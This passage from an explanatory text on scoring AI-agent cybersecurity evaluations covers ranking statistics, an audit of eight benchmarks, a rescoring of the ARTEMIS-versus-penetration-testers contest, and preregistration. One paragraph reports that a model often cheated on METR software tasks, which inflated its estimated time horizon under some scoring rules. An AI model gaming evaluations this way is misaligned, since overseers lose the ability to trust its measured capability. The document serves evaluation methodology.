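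The rules also overlap, so 18 rules that agree are not 18 independent pieces of evidence, and some rules may be better than others. The share of rules that support the conclusion is only the probability that a rule picked at random from this list would support it.

Even if a conclusion holds under 100% of the scoring rules tested, the scores may not measure the right thing. Rowe and colleagues distinguish a method's sensitivity from its faithfulness to the system it describes. For example, if every rule gives credit for flags that an agent copied from a published solution, all of them can support the same wrong conclusion.

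### Comparing whole rankings

With many agents, it helps to summarize how similar two rankings are. Two common measures are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. Both are 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The four agents from the first example rank as follows:

| Agent | Rank by number of valid findings | Rank by severity points (8, 3, 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
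| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of agents under two scoring rules. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. D stays ahead of the other three agents, but all three pairs among A, B and C reverse, so tau = (3 − 3) / 6 = 0. A version called tau-b corrects for ties.

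For n agents without ties, Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Here n = 4 and the squared differences add up to 8, so rho = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Squaring gives extra weight to agents that move a long way. The OECD's handbook also uses the average number of places moved, which is 1 here.

D came first both times, but a reader couldn't tell that from any of these numbers. An evaluator defending a claim about the winner should check the winner directly.

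When the scoring rule changes, broad groups of models often change less than exact ranks do. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models on a summarization task with three versions of the prompt. The average tau was 0.68, so roughly 88 of the 105 pairs of models kept their order. The strongest and weakest groups stayed separate with all three prompts, though models changed places within them.

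The OECD's handbook shows a similar pattern in an index of 23 countries' technological achievement, where three formulas combined the same data with equal weights. Finland ranked first, second or third depending on the formula, and Japan always ranked fourth. South Korea ranked fifth with a simple average but sixteenth with a geometric mean, which heavily penalizes very low scores such as Korea's for the internet and royalties. An agent with excellent exploits but poor stealth could drop in the rankings for the same reason.

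### Sampling noise inside each rule

Rescoring keeps the runs fixed, so it can't show whether the result would be the same with other tasks or another set of runs. A bootstrap estimates how much the result would vary. The evaluator draws tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and resamples the runs for each drawn task in the same way. The evaluator then recalculates the scores and ranks. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the ranking varies by chance. All agents should get the same tasks in each sample, so that an easy sample doesn't favor one of them. The evaluator does this separately for each scoring rule, because a lead may be well beyond chance variation under one rule but within it under another.

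A conclusion can hold under every scoring rule and still depend on which tasks were sampled. Suppose agents N and R each attempt the same 20 tasks once. Both solve eight, only N solves another four, and only R solves another two, so N solves 12 and R solves 10. N might lead under every scoring rule on the list. But when the tasks are bootstrapped, N has the higher success rate in only 73% of the samples, ties in 12% and trails in 15%. Twenty tasks are too few to establish that N is better, and checking more scoring rules won't change that.

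Bootstrapping gives totals that are too low when the score pools the findings from three runs. Drawing three runs with replacement selects all three different runs only 22% of the time, and a repeated run adds no new findings. If every run attacks the same network, as on Zero Energy, the evaluator has only one task to draw from.

Simonsohn and colleagues also test all the rules together. They reanalyzed a study that reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They shuffled the names among the hurricanes and recalculated every result to see what the whole set looks like when names have no effect. An evaluator could similarly choose at random whether to swap two agents' results on each task, rescore them under every rule, and count how often chance alone gives one agent a lead under as many rules as in the actual results.

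### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

The September 2026 audit by Berriche and colleagues, which also produced the findings on unreadable answers, tested how much real rankings depend on such decisions. It covered eight benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. The ten models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models and four models specialized in cybersecurity.

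The audit divides an evaluation into five stages: building the dataset, writing the prompt, generating the answers, extracting and scoring them, and combining the scores. Berriche and colleagues identified 15 failure modes, recurring features of an evaluation that can change a score even when the model's ability stays the same. They checked eight benchmarks for each failure mode and found 34 cases among the 120 combinations of benchmark and failure mode. They also compared each benchmark's documentation with its published code on nine settings, such as the prompt and the scoring rule. Of the 72 settings, 44 were missing from the documentation or contradicted by the code, so anyone who reruns these tests has to make some of the decisions again.

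Some changes needed only rescoring. On RedSage-Bench, the same outputs from the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the answer had to match the correct one exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Other changes required having the model answer again. RedSage-Bench's original settings stopped a model at its first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it had given any answer. Its score rose from 0% to 85.9% after Berriche and colleagues removed this limit and gave it enough room to finish.

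They then ran all the benchmarks with one standard set of procedures and compared the new rankings with the original ones.

| Benchmark | Spearman's rho | 95% interval | Models that moved at least three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | −0.47 | −0.71 to −0.25 | 9 of 10 |
| SecEval | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.15 | 7 of 10 |
| AthenaBench | 0.42 | 0.39 to 0.47 | 3 of 10 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.58 | 4 of 10 |
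| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 4 of 10 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.72 | 4 of 10 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.72 | 2 of 10 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | 0.47 to 0.81 | 2 of 10 |

Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark, while GPT-5.4 never moved more than one place. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on each of the eight benchmarks. On MMLU-CS, the specialized model Primus-Nemotron fell from first place to eighth, and the other three specialized models also dropped. A buyer who relied on the original ranking could therefore have chosen the wrong kind of model.

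The choice of questions doesn't explain these changes. In a bootstrap with 5,000 samples, every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. Small differences between models were much less certain. On SecBench, Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 had standardized scores of 89.7%, 89.1% and 87.7%, and their intervals overlapped.

Model rankings also differed between benchmarks with similar tasks. In both CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, models rate the severity of vulnerabilities and name the group behind an attack. Tau-b between the two benchmarks' rankings was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Berriche and colleagues attribute this largely to different conventions. For instance, CTI-Bench has a scoring option that gives credit for naming a related group, while AthenaBench gives credit only for the correct one. However, the benchmarks also use different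 questions, and with ten models such low values may not be distinguishable from zero, so these results are weaker evidence about scoring rules than the comparisons that kept the answers fixed.

The low correlations in the table overstate how much defensible choices matter, because some of the original settings were faulty. On SecEval, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the benchmark requested answers shorter than the model's interface allowed, so every request failed. That setting is not defensible, so it doesn't belong in a multiverse analysis.

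The standard procedures also involve choices, and Berriche and colleagues name four that have good alternatives: how to extract an answer, how to count unreadable answers, whether to give partial credit, and whether to score the text a model writes or the probability it assigns to each option. The last choice can reverse a ranking. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 beats Gemma-4 by 85.9% to 45.7% when software searches their written answers for the chosen letter, but loses by 59.2% to 86.6% when the score uses probabilities. The audit compares the original rankings with one standard alternative, not with every combination of these choices, and doesn't include repeated runs to measure how much a model's answers vary.

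The standard scoring used GPT-5.4 as the judge, although GPT-5.4 was also one of the models being tested. This seems to have had little effect on the scores. Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models' answers on 22 of the tasks and agreed with 99.6% of GPT-5.4's verdicts.

These are question-answering tests, so the size of the effects may not carry over to agents that attack real systems. On five of the eight benchmarks, changing how the models generated their answers altered the models' ranking more than changing how those answers were read. The difference was greatest on AthenaBench, where the rank correlation (rho) was 0.34 when generation changed and 0.99 when only the reading changed. Rescoring the stored answers would have missed nearly all of that reordering. An agent's scaffold, prompt and token limit also take effect before anything is stored, so evaluators should rerun at least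 a sample of tasks with other reasonable settings.

### Can enough alternatives make any result look fragile?

Requiring a conclusion to hold under every scoring rule, as in an older method from economics called extreme bounds analysis, mostly rewards critics for persistence. Someone who dislikes a result can keep adding rules, and a long enough list will usually include one that reverses it.

It is better to look at which rules produce the exceptions. For the hurricane study, Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyze the data, with estimates of a feminine name's effect ranging from one fewer death to 12 more. A critic could have cited one of the roughly twenty analyses in which feminine names seemed to save lives, but the full chart shows that these require an unusual combination of choices. Supporters also had few analyses to cite, since only 37 gave a statistically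 significant result. Changing almost any arbitrary choice in the original analysis removed its significance, which is much stronger evidence of fragility than one odd exception.

A rule also needs a justification before it goes on the list. Steegen et al. point out that if one option is clearly the most appropriate, variation across the alternatives is uninformative. A rule that counts the same crash 500 times would reverse many rankings of bug-finding tools, but those reversals would be no reason to doubt the rankings. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that researchers' decisions are often defensible without having much theory behind them, so many choices are harder to rule out.

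The opposite trick is to pad the list with near-copies of a favorable rule, which makes a weak result look solid. Evaluators can guard against both tricks by letting outsiders choose the rules. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) describes a procedure for this and a trial of it on a large psychology project. For a contest between agents, each developer could propose rules, and independent reviewers could remove the indefensible and redundant ones.

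## Worked example: rescoring a contest between AI agents and professional penetration testers

In December 2025, Justin Lin, Eliot Jones and colleagues at Stanford University and the security company Gray Swan published *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents searched Stanford's computer science network for vulnerabilities, and one of the agents, ARTEMIS, came second. The paper lists every finding with its ratings, so anyone can rescore the contest.

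### The contest and its formula

The network had about 8,000 hosts. Each professional got a student-level account, a virtual machine and $2,000, and worked for up to ten hours. The agents used the same kind of machine.

ARTEMIS is a scaffold in which a supervisor model assigns work to sub-agents, and a triage module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Lin and colleagues ran it in two configurations. A1 used GPT-5 for everything, while A2 used five models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. Of the other agents, OpenAI's Codex and two versions of CyAgent submitted findings, Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while mapping the network.

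Each valid finding earns points for severity and for complexity. The severity points are the 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1 of the earlier examples, from critical down to informational. For complexity, the researchers rated how hard each vulnerability was to detect (DC) and to exploit (EC), both from 1 to 10. The complexity score is

DC + EC if the tester exploited the vulnerability, and

DC − 0.2 × EC if the tester only verified it.

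A finding is "only verified" if the tester confirmed that the conditions for an attack were present but didn't demonstrate its impact. For example, A2 reported that someone could plant false addresses in the department's name servers, a critical flaw with a DC of 2 and an EC of 8. The finding is worth 18 points (8 + 2 + 8) if exploited and 8.4 points (8 + 2 − 1.6) if only verified.

The table shows the eight highest scores. P1 to P10 are the professionals.

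| Entrant | Valid findings | Invalid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 13 | 0 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| A2 | 9 | 2 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| P2 | 8 | 0 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| P4 | 13 | 0 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| P5 | 7 | 0 | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| P3 | 7 | 0 | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| A1 | 6 | 4, plus 1 duplicate | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| P8 | 4 | 0 | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |

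The other four professionals scored between 25.4 and 48.0, and the best of the other agents, Codex, scored 38.6. A2 therefore beat nine of the ten professionals. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) describes this as "outperforming 90% of human participants".

### P4's missing eight points

Before trying other rules, an evaluator should check that the published findings reproduce the published scores. For 14 of the 15 entrants, the severity points in the list add up to the severity score in the table. The exception is P4, whose six critical, two high, four medium and one low findings are worth 48 + 10 + 12 + 2 = 72 points, but the table gives 64.

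The difference equals one critical finding. The version published at the ICLR 2026 conference still has 64 in the table, although its list and chart of severities both show six critical findings for P4. With 72 points for severity, P4's total rises from 85.8 to 93.8. P4 then moves from fourth place to third, 1.4 points behind A2, and P2 drops to fourth. The other places don't change.

A2 still beats nine professionals after this correction, but its lead over the human ranked just below it shrinks from 5.2 points to 1.4. The analysis below gives both results wherever the two severity scores for P4 lead to different ones.

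### Severity and complexity separately

By severity alone, P4 comes first with 64 or 72 points, followed by A2 with 54, P2 with 45 and P1 with 44. A2 is still second and beats nine of the ten professionals, but P1, the overall winner, drops to fourth. By complexity alone, P1 comes first with 67.4 points, followed by P2 with 45.0 and A2 with 41.2.

The formula adds the complexity and severity scores with equal weight per point, although a single finding can earn up to 20 points for complexity and only 8 for severity. If each complexity point counts for half, P1 has 77.7 points, P4 has 74.9 and A2 has 74.6, so A2 is third. With the corrected severity score, P4 wins with 82.9 and A2 is still third. A2 stays ahead of P4 only if a complexity point is worth more than 0.52 severity points, or 0.93 with the correction. A2 stays ahead of P2 as long as a complexity point is worth less than about 2.4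 severity points.

No reasonable set of severity weights puts A2 above P4 on severity. The table applies the dominance test from the section on severity weights.

| Findings at or above this level | P4 | A2 | P2 | P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| High | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Medium | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Low | 13 | 9 | 8 | 13 |

P4 leads A2 in every row, and would still lead or tie if it had one fewer critical finding. A2 therefore ranks above P4 only because of the complexity score.

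The same test also produces A2's most robust result. A2 leads or ties in every row against eight professionals (P2, P3 and P5 to P10), so it beats them on severity under any weights that never fall as severity rises.

Whether A2 or P1 ranks higher depends on the severity weights, because P1 has more findings but most are minor. On a flat scale of 5, 4, 3 and 2 points for critical, high, medium and low findings, P1 beats A2 by 38 to 37. The *Points Guide* from the bug bounty platform HackenProof uses a much steeper scale of 100, 50, 30 and 10. On that scale, A2 beats P1 by 620 to 400, and P1 finishes sixth.

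### How much credit an unexploited finding deserves

The researchers don't list which findings each tester exploited, but their complexity scores allow a reader to work out how many exploit points were withheld. P4's 13 findings have a total DC of 27 and a total EC of 62. Let V be the EC points of the findings that P4 only verified. Then

27 + (62 − V) − 0.2V = 21.8, so V = 56.

P4 demonstrated only 6 of the 62 exploit points, which means P4 exploited two or three of the 13 findings. The same calculation gives V = 14 for A2, 23 for P1 and 0 for P2, who exploited everything.

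If verified findings earn a fraction f of their exploit points instead of −0.2, the totals become 116 + 23f for P1, 98 + 14f for A2 and 90 for P2. P4's total is 97 + 56f with the printed severity score and 105 + 56f with the corrected one.

| Share of exploit points for verified findings | P1 | A2 | P2 | P4, printed | P4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (as published) | 111.4 | 95.2 | 90 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
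| 0 | 116 | 98 | 90 | 97 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 105 | 90 | 125 | 133 |
| 1 | 139 | 112 | 90 | 153 | 161 |

With the printed score, P4 overtakes A2 once f exceeds 0.024 and P1 once f exceeds 0.58. With the corrected score, P4 overtakes A2 once f exceeds −0.17, which is very close to the published −0.2. Giving verified findings zero exploit points instead of negative points is therefore enough to put P4 ahead of A2.

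Giving less credit for an unexploited vulnerability is reasonable, but a negative value of f is harder to defend. If two verified vulnerabilities are equally severe and equally hard to detect, the one that is harder to exploit earns fewer points. Testers can also lose exploit points for following the rules, which required professionals to document whether destructive actions were feasible without taking them, and agents to identify disruptive exploits without triggering them. Setting f to zero avoids both problems, and A2 then beats eight professionals with the corrected data and nine with the printed data.

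A stricter rule would give no points, not even for severity, unless the tester exploited the vulnerability. P4 would drop far down the ranking, but A2 would have at most 78 points and fall behind P2, who would keep all 90. A2 therefore places third whether unexploited vulnerabilities earn full credit or none, though a different human overtakes it in each case.

### Charging for invalid reports

The formula gives no points for invalid findings but doesn't deduct any either. A2 submitted two, and the three professionals closest to it submitted none. Deducting x points for each invalid finding would make A2's total 95.2 − 2x. A2 would fall behind P2 if x were above 2.6 and behind P4's printed total if x were above 4.7. With P4's corrected total, A2 would drop to third if x were above 0.7 and to fourth if x were above 2.6. P5 would overtake A2 only if x were above 13.4.

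The bug bounty platform HackerOne adds 7 points to a researcher's reputation for a valid report and deducts 5 for one that it closes as "not applicable". Under these rules, which ignore severity and complexity, P1 and P4 earn 91 points each, P2 earns 56, and A2 is fourth with 53. But HackerOne deducts nothing for a report that it considers informative. If A2's two invalid reports were treated that way, A2 would have 63 points and be third.

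Invalid reports matter even more for A1, which submitted four and is only 0.2 points ahead of P8. Deducting just over 0.05 points for each reduces the number of professionals A1 beats from five to four. Lin and colleagues describe how ARTEMIS mistakenly reported that default passwords had worked because the server returned a code for a successful request. The server had sent it back to the login page after a failed attempt.

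### Merging Dell controllers

A1 earned points for finding default passwords on two of Dell's iDRAC controllers, which administrators use to manage servers remotely. Both findings are critical, with a DC and an EC of 3, so each is worth 14 points. Counting them as one reduces A1's total from 53.2 to 39.2. A1 then beats three professionals instead of five, and leads the best of those three, P10, by only 0.2 points.

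There is a case for merging them. The researchers had already marked A1's second report of open file shares as a duplicate, although it concerned 18 hosts. HackerOne similarly advises companies to treat further instances as duplicates, or pay much less for them, if the fix planned for the first report would also cover them.

The case for keeping them separate is that one controller was harder to reach. Its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't open its login page, and no professional got in. ARTEMIS got in with a command-line tool that can skip the security check. The newsletter Rigorous AppSec (2026) objects that the outdated encryption shouldn't have stopped any skilled tester, and therefore doubts the quality of the human baseline.

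An evaluator has to apply the same rule to every entrant. P4 reported outdated software on three generations of iDRAC controllers as three critical findings. A rule that counts the same weakness in the same product family once per entrant would merge P4's three findings as well as A1's pair, while a rule that treats different generations as different products would merge neither. Merging only A1's findings would hold the agent to a stricter rule than the human.

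Each of P4's extra controllers is worth 9 points (8 for severity, 2 for detection and −1 for the exploit that P4 didn't carry out), so merging them removes 18 points. P4's total falls to 67.8 with the printed severity score and to 75.8 with the corrected one. If the evaluator treats WordPress, rather than each plugin, as the product, the same rule would merge P4's two findings about outdated WordPress plugins and remove another 3.4 points.

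| Entrant | Published | After merging the controllers | After also merging the plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 111.4 | 111.4 | 111.4 |
| A2 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| P2 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| P4, corrected | 93.8 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| A1 | 53.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

Merging therefore hurts A1 but makes A2's second place more secure, because P4 is no longer a close rival. P4 also no longer dominates A2 on severity, because it now has four critical findings to A2's five. On severity alone, P4 leads A2 by 56 to 54 if only the controllers are merged, and A2 takes first place by 54 to 53 if the plugins are merged too.

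A2 might deserve more points if the evaluator splits findings instead of merging them. It also got into the older controller, but its list has only one entry for management systems with default or missing passwords. If that entry covers two controllers, counting them separately, as the researchers did for A1, would add 14 points and bring A2's total to 109.2, still behind P1.

### Different labels for similar flaws

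A2's score also depends on severity labels that differ between similar-looking reports. Several entrants reported that anyone could read the university's directory of users and machines without logging in. The researchers rated this critical for A2, P3, P5 and Codex, but low for P1. Exposed credentials may explain the higher rating for A2, P5 and Codex, since the titles of their entries suggest that these reports also covered them. The title of P3's entry, however, mentions only a network endpoint and the details of 27,000 users.

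Rating A2's directory finding as low would lower its total by 6 points to 89.2. A2 would then be fourth, behind P2 and P4's corrected total. Another of A2's critical findings is outdated remote-login software (SSH) on research servers. P1 and one version of CyAgent received only a medium rating for weak or outdated SSH. If only that rating changed to medium for A2, it would have 90.2 points, 0.2 more than P2.

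These comparisons show that second place can depend on a single label. They don't prove that any rating is wrong, because the machines may have differed in importance.

### Would a commercial scanner have found the same things?

Rigorous AppSec argues that ordinary commercial scanners already detect many, perhaps most, of the findings. It cites the outdated iDRAC7 controller, which counted as critical and significantly affected the results. If the contest was supposed to compare agents with real-world professionals, it should have let the professionals use those scanners.

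The criticism of the test conditions is reasonable, but this example doesn't show that the scoring favored the agent. The outdated iDRAC7 was P4's finding, and removing it widens A2's lead over P4. The professionals might still have found more with better tools, and rescoring can't show how much more.

A more general test uses the researchers' detection ratings (DC). A DC of 2 means that a vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw, and a DC of 1 means that the flaw is part of the system's documented functions. If we remove all findings rated 1 or 2 and score the rest by severity, P1 has 30 points, P2 has 24 and A2 has 20, which puts A2 third, ahead of eight professionals. Adding complexity to the score gives the same top three.

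A2 does worse if only the findings rated 2 are removed. Scored by severity, P1 and P2 then have 34 points each, P5 has 31, P3 has 29 and A2 has 28, so A2 beats only six professionals. This rule is hard to justify because it removes findings a scanner can detect but keeps those that are even easier to detect.

### Second place did not cost $18 an hour

The contest's most widely quoted result combines the cost of one ARTEMIS configuration with the ranking of another. A1 cost $18 an hour and beat five of the ten professionals. A2 beat nine but cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that the researchers use for a professional. Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford’s AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) reports that the agent cost $18 an hour and outperformed nine of ten humans.

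The result for A1, the cheaper configuration, is also less robust to changes in scoring. A1 beats four professionals with a small penalty for invalid reports, and three if its password findings are merged. Still, an agent costing $18 an hour found two critical vulnerabilities and did better than some professionals.

Both prices cover only the use of the models. Rigorous AppSec notes that they exclude the cost of having people watch the agents throughout the test, setting up the software and reviewing reports that turned out to be false. Employers also pay more than wages for human testers, so a fair comparison would need the full cost of both the agents and the humans.

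### Changing several rules at once

The table below shows how many of the ten professionals A2 beats under combinations of three of the choices, following the general procedure for sensitivity analysis. It uses P4's corrected severity score. The 3-point penalty is just above the 2.6 points at which P2 overtakes A2 under the published formula.

| iDRAC findings | Share of exploit points for verified findings | No charge for invalid reports | 3 points per invalid report |
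|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | −0.2 | 9 | 7 |
| Separate | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Separate | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Merged | −0.2 | 9 | 8 |
| Merged | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Merged | 1 | 8 | 8 |

A2 beats nine of the ten professionals under four of the 12 rules, eight under seven rules and seven under one rule. The headline result of nine out of ten is defensible but not robust. "At least seven out of ten" is much safer. Among all the rules tried here, only the odd one that removes scanner findings but keeps easier ones has A2 beating fewer than seven. Only P1, P2 and P4 overtake A2 in this table. The next best, P5, is 26.8 points behind A2 in the published ranking, too far for any of these changes to close the gap.

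The ranking of the three best humans is much less certain. P1 wins under the published formula but ranks fourth by severity. P4 ranks fourth in the published table but wins if verified findings get full credit and the controllers count separately. P1 also did a lot of reconnaissance from outside the network before receiving a virtual machine, an advantage that no scoring rule can correct.

### From ten professionals to the profession

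Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for meaningful significance tests. Even if the professionals were a random sample, beating nine out of ten would be compatible with beating anywhere from 55% to nearly 100% of the profession (a 95% confidence interval), and beating seven out of ten with 35% to 93%. These ranges are too narrow, because the researchers recruited partly through referrals and ran each ARTEMIS configuration only once, so another run of A2 could have produced different findings.

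They also warn that ten hours is short compared with the one or two weeks of most penetration tests, and that the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would usually have blocked. According to an appendix, the team designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing ARTEMIS with P2. If A2 ran on that version, it benefited from a professional's work on the same network.

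The formula rewards complexity because, according to the paper, the study was meant to measure technical skill, even though penetration testers usually look for the easiest way in. A tester who finds and exploits a difficult vulnerability shows more skill than one who reports a scanner's output. This is a good argument for a formula that ranks P1 first, but a weaker one for ranking A2 above P4 in a contest about value to a client, because an organization needs to know about a critical vulnerability whether it was hard or easy to find.

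The professionals' instructions asked for the work that would be most valuable to a client and suggested prioritizing severe vulnerabilities, but did not mention points for complexity. The agents' prompt told them to "find, exploit, and log" vulnerabilities, which fits the formula better. P4 followed the professionals' instructions well, with more critical findings than anyone else and no invalid reports, but finished fourth.

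## Fixing the scoring rules before the results are seen

In the contest between ARTEMIS and the professional testers, counting two Dell controllers as one finding cuts the number of professionals that A1 beats from five to three. Both counts are defensible. But anyone who chooses between them after seeing the scores knows which one favors the agent, and readers can't tell whether that knowledge influenced the choice. Evaluators can avoid this problem by preregistering their scoring rules, which means publishing them or depositing a dated copy with a registry before seeing any results.

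### What a free choice of rules does to a result

A dishonest evaluator can try several scoring rules and report the most flattering result. Honest evaluators can produce a similar bias without noticing. If they expect the new agent to win, they will probably recheck the scoring only when it loses, so they mostly correct the errors that hurt it.

Suppose two agents are equally good, and a statistical test gives the new one a false win 5% of the time. An evaluator who can pick among five scoring rules with independent errors has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of finding at least one false win. Rules applied to the same runs share many errors, so the real figure would be between 5% and 23%.

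Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 ways of testing whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the setup, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Trying another setup on a model takes seconds and costs pennies, much less than with human volunteers, and rescoring stored logs costs even less.

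The model GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR tested it in June 2026, and its estimated time horizon on software tasks depended heavily on how those attempts were scored. At 50% reliability, counting them as failures gives 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 (METR, 2026). Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, so there is little reason to suspect that it chose the rule to make this model look weak. The rule settled which number came first, but it couldn't make the measurement reliable, and METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

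### The evidence from psychology and medicine

Vaccaro summarizes how flexible analysis did a lot of damage in psychology. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large.

Since then, many psychologists have adopted preregistration. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as expected if registration prevents selective reporting. This isn't proof, because researchers mostly choose whether to register, and careful researchers may register more often or people may register their riskier hypotheses.

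Medicine started registering studies earlier, and the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now has over half a million entries. This shows that registration is practical even for long and expensive studies, but not how much bias it removes. The case for preregistering cyber evaluations therefore rests on plausible but indirect evidence, and on the fact that writing down the rules takes very little work compared with running the agents.

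### Preregistration in AI evaluation so far

By 2026, some AI researchers were registering their analysis plans before seeing the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) registered its hypotheses, scoring rubrics and categories of alternative analyses, then published a log of changes, including a switch to a different main statistical method. The plan for its second phase required fresh data, but the researchers reused 600 questions from the first. Because the plan is public, readers can see this change and give the second phase less weight. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) registered its statistical plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, when researchers learn which results belong to which group, so they still could not fit the plan to the outcome.

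*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators register their decision criteria before anyone decides whether to deploy a model. This matters most for loosely worded thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level.

Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, preregistered a study of whether it helps a penetration-testing agent to have a second model check each finding before the agent reports it. In a pilot with five versions of the agent and three runs of each, every run of the full version scored higher than every run of the version without the checker. Two equally good versions would show the same complete separation one time in ten, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six ranked runs into two groups of three put the top three runs in one group. Five versions make ten pairs, so chance alone would produce about one such result. The pilot's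 scoring rubric was also written after the runs, to fit the titles of the findings they had produced.

Moutesidis discarded the pilot's statistics and registered a new study of 20 runs. The checker rejected a median of two findings per run, and the share of reported findings judged valid rose from 35% to 47%. For a further study of 40 runs, Moutesidis registered a requirement that the full system keep at least 90% of the true findings, with 95% confidence. The system kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but the lower confidence bound was 87.5%, so Moutesidis reported that it had failed the requirement. Without the registered criterion, it would have been tempting to report the 93.8% as meeting the 90% target.

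Registration gives weaker protection when the evaluator can already run the model. Someone could try fifty setups, choose the best and then register it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), Thomas, Gligorić and Shah therefore propose registering the study for the next suitable model to be released. They tested this on two tasks where the true answer was known. Setups that produced a false result on one model did not do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In a preregistered test on a model released later, six of seven such setups failed to produce the false result. Roughly a quarter of the false results still carried over in the larger comparison, so the method only reduces the problem.

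An institute that has to assess a particular model before its release can't wait for the next one. It can instead finalize the rules on old models and targets, register them, and then run the new model on targets it has kept in reserve. Thomas and colleagues didn't test this variant, but it also prevents the evaluator from tuning the rules to the final data.

### A template and a filled-in example

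Suppose a company uses an AI agent to test its web applications and is considering a newer agent. It has copies of 12 applications that neither agent has attacked. The left column of the table applies to most offensive cyber evaluations, and the right column shows what this company might register.

| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion to be tested | The new agent is worth more to us per run. We will switch if its average lead is at least 3 points and the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the 12 differences between the agents, lies above zero |
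| Unit of counting | One finding per smallest fix, within each run |
| Validity check | An engineer reproduces the flaw on a fresh copy of the application |
| Duplicates | They earn nothing and cost 0.1 points |
| Invalid findings | They cost 0.5 points, because each wastes about half an hour and we value a point at one hour |
| Partial credit | A real flaw that the agent did not exploit earns half its severity points |
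| Severity source and weights | Two engineers separately rate the plausible worst case, and a third settles disagreements. Critical 8, high 5, medium 3, low 2 |
| Attempts and budget | Two runs per agent on each application, 48 in all, with at most four hours and $40 per run. Exact model versions, prompts and scaffolds attached |
| Main aggregation rule | Average the two runs on each application, then average the 12 applications equally |
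| Planned alternatives | Weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2; no deductions; full credit for unexploited flaws; findings pooled over both runs |
| Exclusions | We repeat runs that our own systems interrupt. Refusals and runs that hit a limit keep the score they have earned |
| Amendments | We date each change, give the old rule, the new rule and the reason, and note who had seen which results. We publish the result under both rules |

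A worked example helps expose ambiguities in the scoring rules. If an agent exploits one critical flaw and one low one, reports two medium flaws without exploiting them, and submits three invalid findings and two duplicates, it earns 8 + 2 + 2 × 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 11.3 points. If two engineers calculate different scores from the same list, the company should clarify the rules before registering them.

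The company should also disclose its pilot work. Vaccaro recommends stating how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, because a prompt chosen as the best of fifteen is more likely to have done well by luck than one tried alone.

The decision rule can matter as much as the points. Suppose the new agent leads by 2.4 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 4.2. It is probably better, but the company keeps the old agent because the lead is too small to justify the trouble of switching. If the lead is 4 points, with an interval from 1 to 7, the company switches. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) requires the lower end of the interval to reach the smallest useful gain. Under that stricter rule, the company would keep the old agent in both cases. Either rule is reasonable, so the company has to choose one before it knows the interval.

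### Blinded triage

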